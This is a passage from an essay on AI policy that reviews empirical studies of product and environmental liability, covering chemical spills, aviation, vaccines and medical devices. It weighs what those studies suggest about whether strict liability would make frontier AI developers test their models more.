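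Strict liability reduced both the number and severity of spills, but this result holds only if the analysis allows for the possibility that states choose strict liability partly because of their pollution problems. If a state passes a strict law because it has many spills, a simple comparison can make the law look useless or even harmful. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but the result is less certain than one from comparing otherwise identical states.

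Even so, this finding is probably the most relevant to frontier models, because it concerns strict liability itself and a kind of harm that often falls on outsiders. The companies may have inspected their equipment more often, replaced it or used fewer dangerous chemicals. A count of spills does not show whether they tested more carefully or reduced their dangerous activity.

A large company can also avoid liability by getting a smaller one to do its dangerous work. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied work that exposes people to substances that may make them ill many years later. By the time the victims sue, a small firm may have closed or may have few assets. The study links changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how quickly small corporations entered risky industries. Ringleb and Wiggins conclude that companies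 were probably moving hazardous work into separate firms to protect their assets.

*Accidents Waiting to Happen* suggests that, under the state pollution laws, small firms may have specialised in riskier processes because their limited assets partly protected them from liability, but the number of small firms did not necessarily grow. Strict liability could therefore move dangerous work to existing small firms without creating many new ones, and a count of new companies would not reveal that shift.

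The incentive to use small firms probably applies to AI too. A firm with almost no money cannot train a frontier model unless a richer company pays for the chips, but it could more easily run dangerous tests for a large developer or adapt an open-weight model. Illnesses can take a long time to appear, whereas a cyberattack may happen within days of a model's release. The small firm would therefore probably still exist when a hospital harmed by the attack sued, even if it could not pay.

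### Old planes and new planes

American makers of small aircraft once faced lawsuits over planes they had sold decades earlier. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred product liability claims against them after a plane turned 18 years old. The Act applied immediately to roughly two-thirds of the planes in use, and to others as they reached that age. Lawsuits against typical manufacturers fell from a peak of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001.

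*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used the age limit to study how owners and pilots respond when they can no longer sue. A manufacturer can do little to improve a plane that is already 18 years old, so if accidents become less common at that age, but only after 1994, the likely reason is that owners and pilots are being more careful.

The study compared planes over 18 years old with younger ones, before and after the Act, using data on 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. It adjusted for each plane's model, age and year of manufacture. Losing the right to sue reduced the chance of an accident from about 0.74 per cent a year to 0.66 per cent, a fall of 11 per cent. A separate analysis of planes that turned 18 after the Act gave almost the same result, and a check using an imaginary law dated 1987 found no such effect. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and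 19 suggested a 15 per cent fall, but that could have been due to chance. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok's own summary, gives the published estimate as 13.6 per cent.

Owners also retired some of the affected planes and flew much less at night, when accidents are more often fatal. Pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. This is good evidence for Shavell's distinction between care and activity, though the people changing their behaviour were the potential victims, not the manufacturers.

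The study holds the manufacturers' work constant by design, so it cannot measure whether a company that expects lawsuits tests a new plane more thoroughly. It therefore does not show that manufacturers' liability makes new planes less safe.

An 18-year limit would weaken that incentive only slightly. At a 10 per cent interest rate, a dollar of damages due in 18 years is worth about 18 cents today, so damages after that point matter little to a company designing a plane. A dollar due in five years, the ARCH Act's limit for open-weight models, is worth about 62 cents. A five-year limit could therefore weaken the incentive more, though only if people are still using the model then.

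Plane makers' liability costs grew by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) estimate that this increase reduced sales of new planes by 90 per cent and left pilots flying older ones, which raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which have more accidents.

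That is a very large effect to attribute to liability. Planes last for decades, so the supply of used ones may also have hurt sales. But Cessna and Beech, which had left the market over liability, returned soon after the 1994 Act, and Piper returned in 1995 after a bankruptcy. Their return suggests that liability had kept established companies out.

Strict liability could have a similar side effect in AI if it made new models expensive or delayed them. Customers might keep using an older model with weaker safeguards, or download an open-weight model and adapt it themselves, much as some pilots turned to homebuilt planes. This would do the most harm if the new model was safer than the old one. New planes were usually safer than old ones, but a new frontier model may also be able to do more damage than the model it replaces.

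### Vaccines and the number of trials

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 limited drug companies' liability and created a no-fault system, which lets people injured by vaccines receive compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A similar fund for AI could pay the hospital even if the software firm was bankrupt and nobody could find the stranger. Like insurance, though, it would encourage testing only if careful developers paid less into it.

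Galasso and Luo's implant study describes a 2004 study by the economist Finkelstein of three policy changes meant to increase the use of existing vaccines. Companies afterwards ran 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines. Clinical trials test products before release, so counting them comes closer than counting patents to measuring what strict liability is supposed to encourage.

But more trials may mean that companies were developing more vaccines, not that they were testing each one more thoroughly. The policies also enlarged the market, which gives companies a reason to develop vaccines regardless of the liability rule. The result shows that commercial incentives can greatly increase the amount of testing, but it doesn't show what liability contributes.

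### Which results come closest to measuring testing

| What researchers measured | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Implants after suits against suppliers | 36% fewer patents than expected |
| Innovation | Large manufacturers in the 1980s | 15% higher research intensity at average liability costs; lower at very high costs |
| Innovation | Vaccines after policies to increase use | 2.5 times as many clinical trials |
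| Product withdrawal | Implant materials | About 60% of surveyed suppliers unwilling to sell |
| Product withdrawal | Devices under litigation | Defendants 40% less likely to apply to sell a new one |
| Product withdrawal | New light aircraft, 1976–1986 | Estimated 90% fall in sales |
| Safety | Devices introduced during or after litigation | Safer than earlier devices |
| Safety | Toxic chemicals under state strict liability | Fewer and less severe spills |
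| Users' safety effort | Older aircraft after owners lost the right to sue | 11–13.6% fewer accidents |
| Number and size of firms | Hazardous industries in the 1970s | Substantial changes in small firms' entry |
| Number and size of firms | Polluting industries | Small firms may have taken on riskier work, without necessarily becoming more numerous |

The vaccine study is the only one of these that counts tests, but it cannot isolate the effect of liability. The study of device litigation is probably the most relevant to AI, because it covers lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves and the safety of the devices they released next. Applications to the FDA may have fallen partly because companies tested for longer and so applied later, but distraction, legal advice or a shortage of money could equally explain the fall.

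A direct study would have to record how long companies tested each product, what they looked for and which results made them delay or cancel a launch. It would then compare the records from before and after a change in liability. Frontier developers publish some of this information in system cards, but they choose what to include. A new liability law could change what they publish as well as what they test.

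### What may not carry over to AI

Many of these industries already had safety regulators. The FDA approved Vitek's jaw implant in 1983 after expert panels had reviewed scientific reports and clinical trials. In medicine, liability adds to testing that the law already requires. American frontier developers do not need a regulator's approval before release, so liability could have more effect on how much they test. It could also create more uncertainty. Galasso and Luo found that suppliers withdrew, and they expect this kind of withdrawal to matter more for new technologies and lightly regulated industries, where companies know less about what courts will demand.

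Aircraft and medical devices also produce frequent accidents that researchers can count. Helland and Tabarrok's data included 1,778 aircraft accidents in 1993 alone. If accidents are independent, a total that large typically varies by about 42 from year to year by chance, so a fall of 11 per cent, or nearly 200 accidents, is much larger than the usual variation. If there were ten serious AI incidents a year, the total would typically vary by about three, and an 11 per cent fall would be only about one incident. Researchers might need many years to detect the same improvement, and the models would have changed completely by then.

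A device maker can learn from hundreds of injury reports, but an AI developer trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened must rely much more on its own tests and assumptions.

In the implant and aircraft studies, most victims had used the product. A pilot who cannot sue can avoid flying at night, and a worried buyer can choose another plane or demand a lower price. These responses give a manufacturer some reason to make safe products even without liability. The hospital is not a customer, so it has no such influence on the developer. Liability might therefore improve safety more in cases like this than it did for planes or implants, as long as victims could trace the harm and the developer could pay. The pollution study supports this, since it found an effect where market pressure is usually weakest.

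Most of the studies also do not compare strict liability with negligence. The 1994 aircraft law removed manufacturers' liability for older planes, and the implant suppliers faced a surge in lawsuits without a general change in the legal rule. These studies are more useful for judging whether liability matters than for estimating how much more testing strict liability would produce.

AI companies also replace their products much faster than device makers do. The device litigation lasted about seven years on average, while OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and retired it in February 2026. An AI company that stopped updating a product until its lawsuits ended would lose its customers, so a seven-year slowdown seems unlikely. But a company might replace its model several times before a court decides whether it tested the first version properly.
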